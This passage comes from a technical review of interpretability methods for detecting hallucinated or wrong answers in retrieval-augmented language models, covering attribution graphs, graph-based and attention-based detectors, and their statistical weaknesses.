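Average path depth barely differed, so this study doesn't support the idea that wrong answers come from shallower computation. Its results do match Guo and colleagues' finding that activity is more concentrated for wrong answers, but the difference is tiny. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, the value for correct answers is equivalent to activity spread evenly over about 42 features, compared with about 41 for hallucinated answers.

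Such a small difference is surprisingly significant for groups of 50 and 100 answers. The standard deviation of the entropy would have to be below about 0.1, unless the test treated many paths or tokens from the same answer as independent observations, which would exaggerate the significance. Damianos and colleagues don't say what they counted as one observation.

A simple classifier that combined the five measures reached an AUROC of 0.68. Random guessing scored 0.55 in the same test instead of the expected 0.5, which gives some idea of the noise in such a small sample. The distance between tokens contributed most to the predictions and path depth contributed least. That distance may depend on answer length, because words late in a long answer are further from the image.

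This is only a rough check on Guo and colleagues' result, because it uses the average path instead of the longest, a model half the size, and questions involving images instead of retrieved passages. But if shallow computation were a general sign of wrong answers, one would expect at least some trace of it here.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) tests whether the graphs of failures fall into distinct types. It examines 57 failures on programming, mathematics and instruction-following tasks, 23 of them in detail, and compares Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the same cases. The most important layers were in consistent places, but no single structural measure separated the failures into clear groups. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed some groups. Still, "shallow and fragmented" is unlikely to describe every kind of failure.

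### Which layers do the work

Guo and colleagues also compared how the activity in each graph was spread across Llama 3's 32 layers. A larger share was in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, when the answer was right, and in the early layers when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues suggest that the middle layers combine information from the question and the passages, while a model that relies on early layers may only match the wording of the retrieved text.

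Other research makes the role of the middle layers plausible. In the models that Kahardipraja and colleagues studied, the heads that process the question contribute most in those layers, and *AttnComp* found middle-layer heads that attend to the sentences with the evidence. Neither result shows that more activity in these layers makes an answer right. A model may also have more to combine in them when the retriever has found the evidence, so the general comparison can't show whether the activity leads to correct answers or just results from better passages.

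Guo and colleagues also leave unclear exactly what they measured. Their text describes a share of "activated neurons", but their charts are labelled "attribution mass". These can differ considerably, since a layer can have many active neurons that contribute little to the answer. And because the values are shares, a larger share in the middle layers means a smaller share elsewhere, even if the early layers contributed the same amount in both groups.

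### Routing between question and answer

To study failures when the evidence is available, Guo and colleagues used Mix-MuSiQue, their set of 667 questions with both supporting and distracting passages. Llama 3 8B answered about 377 of them correctly (56.5%) and about 290 incorrectly. The six measures come from the general comparison, and the Mix-MuSiQue results concern a different property, which the researchers call routing.

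They sort tokens into three regions. *Q* contains the question. *Ans_EXT* contains the tokens of the model's output that they can trace to the retrieved text, and *Ans_INT* contains the rest of the output. For each layer $\ell$, they add up the attribution from every token in one region to every token in another:

$$R_\ell(X, Y) = \sum_{i \in X,\; j \in Y} w^{\ell}_{i,j}.$$

$X$ and $Y$ can each be any of the three regions, and $w^{\ell}_{i,j}$ is the weight of the edge from token $i$ to token $j$ at layer $\ell$. For example, if "McGraw" appears in a passage, the total from *Q* to *Ans_EXT* includes the edge from "play" in the question to "McGraw" in the output.

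The graphs of correct answers had relatively more attribution within the question ($Q \to Q$), while those of incorrect answers had relatively more from the question to output that matches the passages ($Q \to \text{Ans\_EXT}$). This difference was clearest in layers 0 to 7. In the later layers, both groups of graphs mostly showed the answer being refined, although those of correct answers still had slightly more attribution within the question.

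Guo and colleagues call the pattern in right answers "question-constrained evidence grounding". In their account, the model first works out what the question asks for, and that requirement continues to limit which evidence it uses. They call the pattern in wrong answers "surface-aligned evidence grounding", where the model picks up text that resembles the question without meeting its conditions. "Tim McGraw" fits this description well. He sings on the track and appears in the film, so passages about him match most of the words in the question, but he is not the character it asks for.

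The other printed example fits less well because the model did not copy a tempting wrong answer from a passage. Asked when Allied troops landed in the region that borders the Sahel, the model noted that the passages mention North Africa and Operation Torch, but wrote that they don't give the landing date. It failed to connect the facts or find the date, and its final answer was "Not mentioned" instead of 8 November 1942.

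The larger problem is that the regions leave out the passages, although Guo and colleagues do treat them as a region later, when they change the model's attention. An edge from the question to the output does not measure how much the model took from the retrieved text, even when the output contains a name that appears there. The right answer to a multi-hop question usually also appears in the passages, so "James Canter" would count as *Ans_EXT* just as "Tim McGraw" does. To show that wrong answers rely too much on context, a researcher would need to measure the flow from the supporting passages and from the distractors separately.

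*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this kind on models that refine a whole text over several rounds. The prompts contained a network of facts, some of which formed a chain leading to the right option. Attribution fell on this chain as much in 69 wrong answers as in 286 correct ones, whereas it should have shifted away from the chain in wrong answers if distractors had caused them. The models apparently found the relevant facts and then failed to draw the right conclusion from them. Models like Llama, which write one token at a time, may behave differently, but the result shows that a wrong answer to a prompt with distractors is not in itself evidence that the distractors caused it.

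The totals also depend on the number of tokens in each region. Suppose a question has 20 tokens, which form 190 pairs of an earlier and a later token. If 30 tokens in the output match the passages, there are 600 pairs from the question to these tokens, and if 60 match, there are 1,200. If every pair had the same weight, the share within the question would drop from 24% to 14% of the two totals combined, even though the model had processed the question in the same way. Guo and colleagues plot "relative" weights without explaining what they are relative to, so it is unclear whether they corrected for this.

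Even if measured correctly, $Q \to Q$ would be a doubtful measure of how well the model understands the question. The causal mask prevents later output from changing the model's activations at the question's tokens, so the direct contributions between these tokens are fixed before the model writes its first word. A difference in $Q \to Q$ between right and wrong answers must come from the prompts, or from how the method weights each contribution by its effect on the output. If it comes from the prompts, some questions may just be easier for the model to process. The graphs also freeze attention, so they miss the question's influence on which passage the model attends to. That influence may be the main way the question constrains the use of evidence.

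The findings about early layers are also hard to reconcile. Wrong answers had more early-layer activity in the general comparison, but on Mix-MuSiQue, right answers had more early-layer attribution within the question. These findings could both be true if the extra early activity in wrong answers is at the passage tokens, as the explanation about matching surface wording would suggest. The region analysis can't confirm this because it excludes those tokens.

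### Too much context or too much memory

Guo and colleagues blame wrong answers on too much reliance on the retrieved text, while Sun and colleagues blame nearly the opposite, too much reliance on parametric knowledge and too little use of the text. Sun and colleagues suggest that early layers can already produce a truthful response when the passages are sufficient, and that knowledge added in later layers can then make that response wrong. Guo and colleagues, however, treat heavy reliance on early layers as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

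Different labels could produce such a conflict even if both studies had examined the same answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, from these sources:

| Source of the answer | Number | Correct? | Supported by the passages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supporting passage | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Memory, true but in no passage | 30 | Yes | No |
| A distractor | 25 | No | No |
| Memory, false | 5 | No | No |

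Of the 70 correct answers, 30 (43%) come from memory, compared with 5 of the 30 wrong ones (17%). A researcher who sorts by correctness would conclude that wrong answers rely less on memory and more on the passages. One who sorts by support would instead conclude that memory is the problem, because 35 of the 60 unsupported answers (58%) come from memory and none of the 40 supported ones do.

The reversal occurs only if many true answers come from memory. If 5 did instead of 30, memory would account for 11% of the correct answers but 17% of the wrong ones, so both ways of sorting would point to memory. Models of this size answer few multi-hop questions without documents (Qwen-3 8B answered 22% in Jain and Vedam's test on HotpotQA), so the labels alone probably don't explain the conflict.

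The tasks may matter more. Sun and colleagues deliberately limited their study to cases where the retrieved text is accurate and relevant. Much of their data consists of news summaries and business descriptions, where the model is given the material it is supposed to write about. With few distractors to copy, unsupported details are more likely to come from memory or from combining facts wrongly. Multi-hop datasets surround the evidence with distractors, and even the supporting passages contain a plausible wrong answer, the bridge entity. A model can therefore make more mistakes on these datasets by copying the wrong text.

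*Parameters vs. Context* (2026) tests TRACE, a way of training models to handle conflicts between memory and retrieved text. The training worked best when sources contradicted each other or suggested misleading answers. It helped less on multi-hop questions with only partly relevant passages, where the model has to find the right paragraphs and link them. This difference is some evidence that the two kinds of failure have different internal causes, though results from a single training method can't establish this. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that the structural signs of an error differ between logic, arithmetic and word problems.

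The difference between the models is probably not the main reason for the conflict. Sun and colleagues did their main analysis on Llama 2 7B, but their scores also helped detect unsupported statements by Llama 3 8B, the model that Guo and colleagues used.

The measurements also don't fully support either diagnosis. Sun and colleagues use two scores that are only proxies, and Guo and colleagues infer reliance on the passages from edges that start at the question. Neither study directly measures how much of a wrong answer came from the retrieved text and how much from the model's memory.

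For a direct comparison, researchers could run one model on one set of questions with verified evidence and label each answer for correctness and support. They could then calculate both sets of scores for the same answers and compare the flow from supporting passages, distractors and memory. If correct answers from memory explain the conflict, the two diagnoses should agree more when researchers exclude those answers. If the tasks explain it, the diagnosis should change when they add distractors to a summarisation task or remove them from a multi-hop question.

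## Detecting wrong answers from the structure of the graph

Guo and colleagues also trained a detector on their graphs to predict from a single graph whether the answer is right. On all three sets of multi-hop questions, it did better than asking Llama 3 8B to judge its own answer. But they didn't compare it with simpler detectors, so the gain may come from something basic, such as the answer's length. Detectors for arithmetic, word problems and code also beat their baselines.

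### How the detector works

The detector is a graph transformer, a small neural network that takes a graph as its input. Each node starts with a short list of numbers that encode its type (question, retrieved context, answer or intermediate), its counts of incoming, outgoing and total edges, and its PageRank. Each edge has one number, $\tanh(w)$, where $w$ is the attribution weight. Tanh maps every weight to a value between −1 and 1, which keeps small weights such as 0.1 and 0.5 distinct but makes large ones such as 3 and 30 almost equal.

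These lists don't include the token or any transcoder features, so the detector can't learn, for example, that questions about singers are hard. This makes it a fairer test of structure than a detector that uses the text.

Two identical layers then update the vector $h_v$ of each node $v$, in two steps per layer:

$$\tilde h_v = h_v + \text{MP}\big(v, \{h_u, e_{uv}\}_{u \in N(v)}\big), \qquad h_v' = \tilde h_v + \sum_{u \in V} \alpha_{vu}\, W \tilde h_u .$$

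The first step, message passing (MP), adds information from the neighbours $N(v)$, the nodes that share an edge with $v$. The second step, attention, lets $v$ draw on every node in the graph. In the invented *Country Strong* graph, the first round of message passing brings information from S (the model's own sentence) and P2 (the cast list) to the answer. The second round of message passing can also bring in information from the question and P1, which connect to the answer only through S.

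Graphs have different numbers of nodes, but the classifier needs a fixed-length input, so the detector pools the node vectors by taking their mean, sum and maximum. It combines the result with whole-graph measures, such as the longest path, density and maximum PageRank, after passing those measures through a separate small network. The classifier then estimates the probability that the answer is right, and the detector predicts that the answer is wrong if this probability is below 0.5.

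### The comparison with self-judging

For each question set, Guo and colleagues used 500 graphs for training and validation and another 500 for testing, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. For the baseline, they showed Llama 3 8B the question, the passages and its own reasoning, and asked whether its answer was correct. If "Yes" was more probable than "No", the baseline classified the answer as right. The graph detector was more accurate on all three sets, with a reported average improvement of 11.53%.

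They don't say whether the 11.53% gain is relative or in percentage points, and the accuracies for each set appear only in a bar chart. It may be relative, because elsewhere in the paper they describe a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% as a 9% improvement, which is a relative gain. If self-judging were right 60% of the time, a gain of 11.53 points would bring the detector to 71.5%, while a relative gain would bring it to only 66.9%. Either gain is probably too large to be chance, since the margin of error for 500 test answers is about four points.

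The comparison favours the graph detector, though. It learned from hundreds of labelled answers, while the baseline had no training and a fixed threshold. Language models often rate their own answers as correct. Suppose the model outputs "Yes" for 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy on a balanced test is then 60%, even if the probability of "Yes" is noticeably lower for wrong answers. A researcher could use the training answers to find a better threshold for the same two probabilities. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would also have been a fairer measure than accuracy.

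A more demanding baseline would be a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states (its residual-stream vectors). Guo and colleagues criticise methods that use a single layer's hidden state for giving only a static view of the model, but they report no comparison with such a method.

### Length and graph size

The detector can also detect each graph's size. If every node had the same vector, doubling the number of nodes would double the sum of the vectors but leave their mean and maximum unchanged. Because each vector records its node's type, the sum can also indicate how many nodes belong to the answer. Even without pooling, the average degree and the density together determine the number of nodes.

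The graph's size could help detect wrong answers without showing how the model combines evidence, because it might only reflect an unusually short or long answer, which a program could spot by counting words. To rule this out, researchers would need to train a classifier on only the lengths of the prompt and answer, which Guo and colleagues don't report doing.

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* shows how heavily a graph network can rely on position. The paper's graphs connect the written steps of a chain of reasoning, not the model's internal features. A step's relative position accounted for 54.9% of feature importance in correct chains and 22.8% in incorrect ones. Absolute position mattered more in the incorrect chains.

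*Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a text-only control for a similar detector. The researchers built graphs of the correlations between neurons in three models that read images and text, and trained classifiers on the graphs to recognise hallucinated answers. For the control, they trained classifiers on the average word vector of each question and answer. The graph classifiers did better for all three models, so the graphs contained more than simple vocabulary clues. But averaging removes the number of words, so the graph classifiers may have relied partly on length. The paper presents the result as evidence that graphs are informative, not as a competitive detector.

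### Checking single steps of reasoning

Zhao and colleagues tested a graph-based detector more thoroughly, on problems without retrieved text. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), builds a graph for each step that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes while solving a problem. A standard classifier then uses a few dozen properties of the graph to predict whether the step is right. The problems were logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and school math word problems from GSM8K.

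A larger language model and a program that checked the calculation both labelled each step of the logic and arithmetic problems, and only steps on which the two agreed were kept. For GSM8K, the language model alone labelled the steps. Everything after the first wrong step was also discarded, because it is unclear whether a correct calculation that uses a wrong number should count as right.

The table gives the AUROC for CRV, for the best of ten baselines, and for the better of the two hidden-state probes among them:

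| Task | Wrong steps | CRV | Best baseline | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.536 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.544 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.560 |

CRV outperformed the baselines on every dataset, but by much less on GSM8K, which is closest to ordinary language. Its score on GSM8K is near the 0.68 that Damianos and colleagues reached with graphs of answers about images. The best baseline for both arithmetic and GSM8K was "energy", a confidence score computed from the output logits in one short calculation.

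The probes did suspiciously badly. Zhao and colleagues chose the layer for each probe on held-out data, and for logic and GSM8K the best choice was layer 0, which holds the word embeddings before the model has computed anything. The probes may have had too few errors to learn from. Only about 250 of the 126,624 logic steps were wrong, and each probe had to find a pattern in 4,096 numbers per step. With so few examples, CRV has an advantage simply because it uses a short list of properties. The result shows only that these probes didn't find the information in the hidden states, which may still contain it.

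The choice of classifier explains little of CRV's success. Plain logistic regression on the same graph properties scored 0.764 for logic, 0.895 for arithmetic and 0.738 for GSM8K, beating the main version of CRV on two of the three tasks.

### How much the shape of the graph contributes

Zhao and colleagues divide CRV's properties into three families. Global statistics cover the number of active features and the model's confidence in its next token. Node statistics describe how strongly features are active, how much they influence the output and which layers they are in. Topological statistics describe the graph's shape, such as its density, its most central nodes and the lengths of its paths. The researchers removed one family at a time and retrained the classifier on the arithmetic problems. The last column of the table gives the share of correct steps that the classifier flags by mistake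 when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Properties used | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.925 | 37.1% |
| Without topological statistics | 0.909 | 39.2% |
| Without global statistics | 0.896 | 44.5% |
| Without node statistics | 0.883 | 49.1% |

In the arithmetic result, removing information about the graph's shape hurt detection the least. Guo and colleagues' six measures all describe shape, and their detector has no information about the strength of individual features or the model's confidence. If the arithmetic result also holds for RAG, their detector leaves out the most useful information.

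The graph's shape may still be informative despite the ablation result. When two families of statistics carry much of the same information, removing either one barely hurts performance because the other makes up for it. A classifier trained on topological statistics alone might still do well, but Zhao and colleagues don't report one. The node statistics also depend on the graph, since calculating a feature's influence on the output requires the edges. Testing a classifier that used only a list of active features, without edges, would show whether the graph is worth building.

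Even the global statistics may indirectly measure text length. The transcoders for Llama 3.1 allow at most 128 active features per token and layer. With 32 layers, a text of 100 tokens can have up to 409,600 active features, and a text of 200 tokens twice as many. The total number of active features, which differed clearly between right and wrong GSM8K steps, may therefore mostly reflect how much text came before. Zhao and colleagues don't report a length-only baseline. They tested arithmetic problems with five, seven and ten operators separately, and CRV still performed best at each level, so differences in difficulty don't explain the whole result.

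Another of their tests asks when the warning signs appear. CRV normally traces the last token of a step, after the model has written it. In a second version, the researchers traced the last token before the step began:

| Task | Graph before the step | Graph after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.687 | 0.759 |
| Arithmetic | 0.860 | 0.925 |
| GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.702 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the signs of an error are clearest once the model has finished the step. The results on logic and arithmetic fit that conclusion, but on GSM8K the graph from before the model had written any of the step predicted errors just as well. That graph may reflect a faulty plan or only the difficulty of the problem. Detecting hard problems is useful for deciding which answers to check, but it doesn't show what went wrong in a particular answer. The same doubt applies to RAG, because the right and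 wrong answers there belong to different questions.

### Transfer to other tasks

If errors left the same trace everywhere, a detector trained on one task would also work on another. For CRV this mostly failed:

| Trained on | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

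The detector trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on GSM8K, below the 0.626 of the energy score, which needs no training. Two results are below 0.5, which means the detector ranked correct steps as more suspect than wrong ones. The patterns that indicated an error in logic must have been slightly more common in correct steps on GSM8K. A detector trained on all three tasks did well on arithmetic and GSM8K, so one detector can learn several kinds of error, but it needs examples of each.

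In each experiment, Guo and colleagues trained and tested the RAG detector on answers from the same question set, and they report no test on a different one. Even if a detector trained on HotpotQA worked well on MuSiQue, that would be limited evidence that it works on other kinds of questions, since both sets consist of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles. A company that wants to check answers about insurance contracts would probably have to label several hundred of its own answers first.

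### Errors in code

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to code, again without retrieval. Gemma 2 2B, a model about a quarter the size of Llama 3.1 8B, wrote short programs in three languages. GPT-4o labelled each line as right or wrong, and a classifier predicted the label from the line's attribution graph.

| Language | CodeCircuit | Best baseline | Best result after training on another language |
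|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.799 | 0.514 | 0.554 |
| Java | 0.681 | 0.575 | 0.622 |
| C++ | 0.722 | 0.591 | 0.593 |

Most of the advantage disappears in transfer between languages, though He and colleagues call the transfer robust. For Python, the score falls from 0.799 to 0.554 at best. None of the eight baselines was trained on labelled lines, and they don't include a trained hidden-state probe.

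The labels may also make the task easier. GPT-4o was instructed to count every line after the first violation of the task as wrong too. Unless He and colleagues discarded those later lines, which they don't mention, the line number alone is a strong predictor of whether a line is wrong. The following estimates assume that all programs are equally long and that the first error is equally likely at any line. If nearly all programs are error-free, a wrong line comes later than a right one about 67% of the time. If every program contains an error, the figure is 83%. A detector that used only line numbers would therefore have an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83, and CodeCircuit's scores of 0.68 to 0.80 fall inside that range.

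The graph properties include the total number of active features, which grows as the program gets longer, so the classifier could easily have used length as a clue. Its score also rose from about 0.80 for 10-line Python programs to nearly 0.92 for 30-line ones. He et al. attribute the rise to richer internal activity in longer programs. Comparing the classifier with a baseline that used only the line number would show how much of the rise remains after accounting for line position.

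### Graphs made from attention alone

*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHARM, a detector that uses graphs built directly from the model's attention weights, without transcoders. Each token is a node, and the edge between two tokens carries the attention weights from every head in every layer, so each edge has 1,024 numbers in a model like Llama 3.1 8B. Nodes can also carry hidden states. CHARM drops the weakest edges and applies message passing to the remaining graph.

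An attention graph shows where heads attended, but not what information they moved or what the feed-forward layers did with it. CHARM still beat the other detectors in its tests, and Frasca and colleagues report that the graph structure contributed to this and that transfer to new datasets was promising. Adding hidden states seemed to help most with errors that didn't concern the supplied text. Since CHARM combines attention graphs with hidden states, it would be natural to compare it with Guo and colleagues' detector, but nobody appears to have tested the two on the same RAG answers.

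*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) presents TOHA, which is designed for RAG and needs no trained classifier. It measures how far apart the prompt and the response are in the attention graph and averages the result over a few heads. Ten heads were enough, and the same heads gave higher values for hallucinated responses across several datasets. The score is probably better at detecting unsupported statements than answers copied from the wrong passage. For example, the wrong answer "Tim McGraw" appears in the prompt, so the response may be closely connected to the prompt.

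The third method, from *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026), looks for bottlenecks, where information from many tokens has to pass through one. The researchers tested four models on general-knowledge questions without retrieved passages. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, attention was spread more widely during hallucinated answers. In Phi-4 and Qwen3 32B, tokens attended more to themselves. The method worked worst on Qwen3 32B, the largest model and the only one that reasons at length before it answers. A detector tuned to one model may therefore rely on a pattern that doesn't indicate hallucination in another. The Llama result also differs from the finding that wrong RAG answers have more concentrated attribution graphs, although attention graphs measure something different.

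Measuring every edge would make the number of inputs depend on the length of the text, so Jalilifard and colleagues summarise each head with a few percentiles and the entropy of its attention. This keeps the number of inputs constant, but their values can still vary with the length of the text. For example, attention spread evenly over 100 tokens has an entropy of 4.6 nats, compared with 5.3 nats over 200 tokens.

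### False alarms when errors are rare

A balanced test makes a detector look more useful than it will be in practice. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are really wrong. If a share $\pi$ of all answers is wrong, and the detector flags a share $s$ of the wrong answers and a share $f$ of the right ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Take a detector that is right about 75% of the wrong answers and 75% of the right ones, and apply it to 1,000 answers:

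| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 375 of 500 | 125 of 500 | 75% |
| 10% | 75 of 100 | 225 of 900 | 25% |
| 2% | 15 of 20 | 245 of 980 | 6% |

The detector is the same in every row. When one answer in ten is wrong, three out of four alarms are false. The last row uses the rough error rate that *Why RAGs Hallucinate* found for commercial products, and at that rate only about one alarm in 17 is correct. Precision is higher for a small model on hard questions. Llama 3 8B answered 43.5% of the Mix-MuSiQue questions wrongly, which would give a precision of 70%.

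A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the middle row, only 25 of the 700 unflagged answers are wrong, an error rate of 3.6% compared with 10% for all answers. The detector helps if a flag only triggers a second search or a check by a stronger model. It helps much less if a person has to read 300 flagged answers to find 75 errors, or if the system withholds 225 right answers from its users.

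Zhao and colleagues tested CRV with the natural share of errors, so their figures show the effect directly. If CRV were set to catch 95% of wrong steps, then among 10,000 arithmetic steps it would flag 114 of the 120 wrong ones and about 3,660 correct ones, a precision of 3%. Among 10,000 GSM8K steps, it would flag 627 of the 660 wrong ones and about 7,440 correct ones, a precision of 7.8%, compared with 6.6% for picking steps at random.

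A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more errors. The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average precision over all thresholds, and for a random detector it equals the share of wrong steps. CRV's area was 28.9% for arithmetic, 14.3% for GSM8K and 1.0% for logic. The arithmetic result is about 24 times the chance level, which can't be seen from the AUROC of 0.925, while the GSM8K result is only about twice the chance level.

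### What a graph costs

Building an attribution graph takes many passes through the model, compared with one extra pass for self-judging. Zhao and colleagues limited each graph to 4,096 features and traced 16 at a time, which makes up to 256 backward passes for one step of reasoning. Their logic and arithmetic solutions had about seven steps on average, so checking a whole solution could take nearly 1,800 backward passes. Before building any graphs, they had to train the transcoders on 10 billion tokens of text with 32 Nvidia H200 chips.

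*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports a running time of 14 to 24 minutes per graph on a single Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre chip. That time includes grouping the features, a step a detector doesn't need. At that speed, checking 1,000 answers a day would take 10 to 17 such chips running around the clock. Guo and colleagues don't report how long their graphs take to compute.

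Attention graphs take far less computation because the model computes the weights anyway, but long prompts still require a lot of memory. With 4,000 tokens there are about 8 million pairs of an earlier and a later token, and each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B has a weight for every pair. Stored at two bytes each, the weights would fill about 16 gigabytes, as much as the model itself. A program can avoid this by summarising each layer's weights and discarding them before moving on to the next layer, which works for the percentiles used by Jalilifard and colleagues.

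Attribution graphs have no such shortcut yet. He et al. say the main limitation of their method is the computation it requires, and they suggest tracing only the most critical points of a program. To save memory, they skipped every prompt longer than 550 characters, about the length of one retrieved paragraph.

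## Detecting wrong answers from other internal signals

Computing an attribution graph for a single token can take hundreds of passes through the model. Other detectors need only one or two, because they use values the model computes anyway, such as attention weights and hidden states. Several are fairly good at recognising answers that the documents don't support. But unlike Guo and colleagues' graph detector, they don't predict whether an answer is correct, so a high score doesn't show that they would catch an answer like "Tim McGraw".

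### Scores for context and memory

Sun and colleagues turned the two ReDeEP scores into a detector. They add up the parametric knowledge scores $\mathcal{P}$ of selected feed-forward layers and subtract the external context scores $\mathcal{E}$ of selected attention heads:

$$H = \alpha \sum_{\ell \in F} \mathcal{P}^{\ell} - \beta \sum_{(\ell,h) \in A} \mathcal{E}^{\ell,h}.$$

A higher $H$ suggests that an answer is more likely to be wrong. On RAGTruth answers by Llama 2 7B, $H$ reached an AUROC of 0.733 when computed token by token and 0.746 for longer chunks of text. Choosing the layers $F$, the heads $A$ and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ requires labelled answers.

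For each sentence of an answer, Tan and colleagues computed the context score of all 448 heads in Qwen3 0.6B and the parametric score of all 28 layers. They dropped redundant scores and trained a support vector classifier on the remaining 341. They flagged an answer as unsupported if the classifier flagged any of its sentences. On questions about financial reports, they caught 90% of the unsupported answers this way, but only 64% of the answers they flagged were unsupported. The F1, here the harmonic mean of those two percentages, was 0.747. When they asked Qwen3 0.6B directly whether the answers were supported, its F1 was 0.315.

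The classifier's training labels came from LettuceDetect, a checker that uses only the text, so the classifier may partly have learned to imitate LettuceDetect. Tan and colleagues kept an answer only if at least one of two LLM judges agreed with LettuceDetect's label, which probably also removed some of the hardest cases.

*LUMINA* needs no training and no selection of heads or layers. It runs the model over the finished answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones, and compares the two predictions for each token. Its developers define the distance between the predictions $P$ and $Q$ as a sum over pairs of tokens, which simplifies to

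$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_P$ is the average of the token embeddings, each scaled to length 1 and weighted by its probability under $P$. Suppose the model gives "James" 0.9 and "Tim" 0.1 with the cast list in the prompt, and 0.2 and 0.8 with random documents. If the two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.5, $E$ is 0.245. If their similarity is 0.9, $E$ is only 0.049, so a switch between two similar names hardly registers. A distractor that moved the model from "James" to "Tim" by the same amount would also get the same score as the cast list.

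The second score in *LUMINA* uses the logit lens to measure how late the model settles on its most probable token. *LUMINA* treats late settling as a sign that the model is using stored knowledge. But in the models that Kahardipraja and colleagues studied, the heads that copy from the passage contribute mostly in later layers, so copying could raise the score too.

The developers tested their interpretation. For example, they predicted that the second score would be higher when the model answers without documents, and it was for all four models they tried. This makes the interpretation more credible, though a score that measured only the model's uncertainty might also be higher without documents.

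On RAGTruth answers by Llama 2 7B, *LUMINA* reached an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.727 for ReDeEP, but ReDeEP was very slightly ahead for Llama 3 8B. *LUMINA* had a much larger lead on HalluRAG, a set of questions generated from Wikipedia, where it scored between 0.915 and 0.990 and ReDeEP between 0.677 and 0.787. However, the published precision and recall figures imply that those scores rest on only 79 test answers per model, of which 10 to 20 were unsupported. A far simpler measure, the average entropy of the model's predictions, also reached 0.910 for Llama 2 7B and 0.919 for Mistral 7B.

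*LUMINA* averages its scores over all tokens, so one invented sentence in a long summary can go unnoticed. GPT-5 classified 50 of the unsupported answers that the method missed and attributed 64% of them to the low scores that summaries generally receive. The method is fast, however, taking 0.5 to 0.9 seconds per answer on an Nvidia H100.

### Sparse features

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGLens, a detector that uses the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of a few hand-designed scores. RAGLens converts the model's hidden states at one layer into SAE features. For Llama 2 7B, it uses layer 15 and an SAE with about 131,000 features. RAGLens then works in three steps.

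It first reduces each feature to one number per answer, the feature's highest activation at any answer token:

$$\bar z_k = \max_{1 \le t \le T} z_{t,k}.$$

This is called max pooling. It preserves the signal from a feature that fires on a single invented date in a 200-word answer, whereas averaging would dilute that signal.

RAGLens next keeps the 1,000 features that have the most mutual information with the label $y$, which records whether the answer contains unsupported text. After sorting each feature's values into 50 bins, it computes

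$$I(\bar z_k; y) = \sum_{\bar z_k,\, y} p(\bar z_k, y)\, \log_2 \frac{p(\bar z_k, y)}{p(\bar z_k)\,p(y)}.$$

If a feature fires in 30 of 100 unsupported answers and 10 of 100 supported ones, knowing whether it fired gives 0.047 bits of information about the label, where 1 bit would fully determine it. A feature that fires equally often in both groups gives none. Most single features are about this weak, so the detector has to combine many of them.

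The last step is a generalised additive model, which learns a separate curve $f_j$ for each feature and adds up the results:

$$\log \frac{p(y=1)}{p(y=0)} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(\bar z_j).$$

Because the model adds the curves together, a user can see how much each feature contributed to a warning and at which token that feature was most active. Xiong and colleagues found that the model also predicted better than two more complex classifiers.

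RAGLens reached an AUROC of 0.841 on RAGTruth answers by Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.746 for ReDeEP. On answers by Llama 2 13B, RAGLens reached 0.896 and ReDeEP 0.824. With 450 test answers per model, the margin of error is about 0.04, so chance is unlikely to explain RAGLens's higher scores. But RAGLens was trained on the whole RAGTruth training set, while ReDeEP combines only two kinds of score.

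The sparse features seem to add little accuracy. When Xiong and colleagues replaced them with raw hidden states and kept the other steps, the detector performed about equally well if it could use many dimensions, but the SAE features helped if it could use only a few. Pooling had a clearer effect. Using only the last token instead of the maximum across tokens lowered the AUROC from 0.884 to 0.810 on questions and from 0.819 to 0.751 on summaries.

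Max pooling also makes RAGLens sensitive to answer length. A feature that fires on one token in 1,000, whether the text is supported or not, will appear in about 10% of 100-token answers and 26% of 300-token answers. If unsupported answers tend to be longer, such a feature helps predict the label even though it is unrelated to support. Xiong and colleagues analyse max pooling mathematically, but they assume that supported and unsupported answers have the same length, and their baselines don't include a classifier that uses only length.

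### How well RAGLens transfers

Detectors trained on one of RAGTruth's three tasks often did much worse on another. The AUROC scores below are for detectors based on Llama 2 7B.

| Trained on | Summaries | Questions | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.644 |
| Questions | 0.708 | 0.884 | 0.661 |
| Business descriptions | 0.539 | 0.662 | 0.845 |

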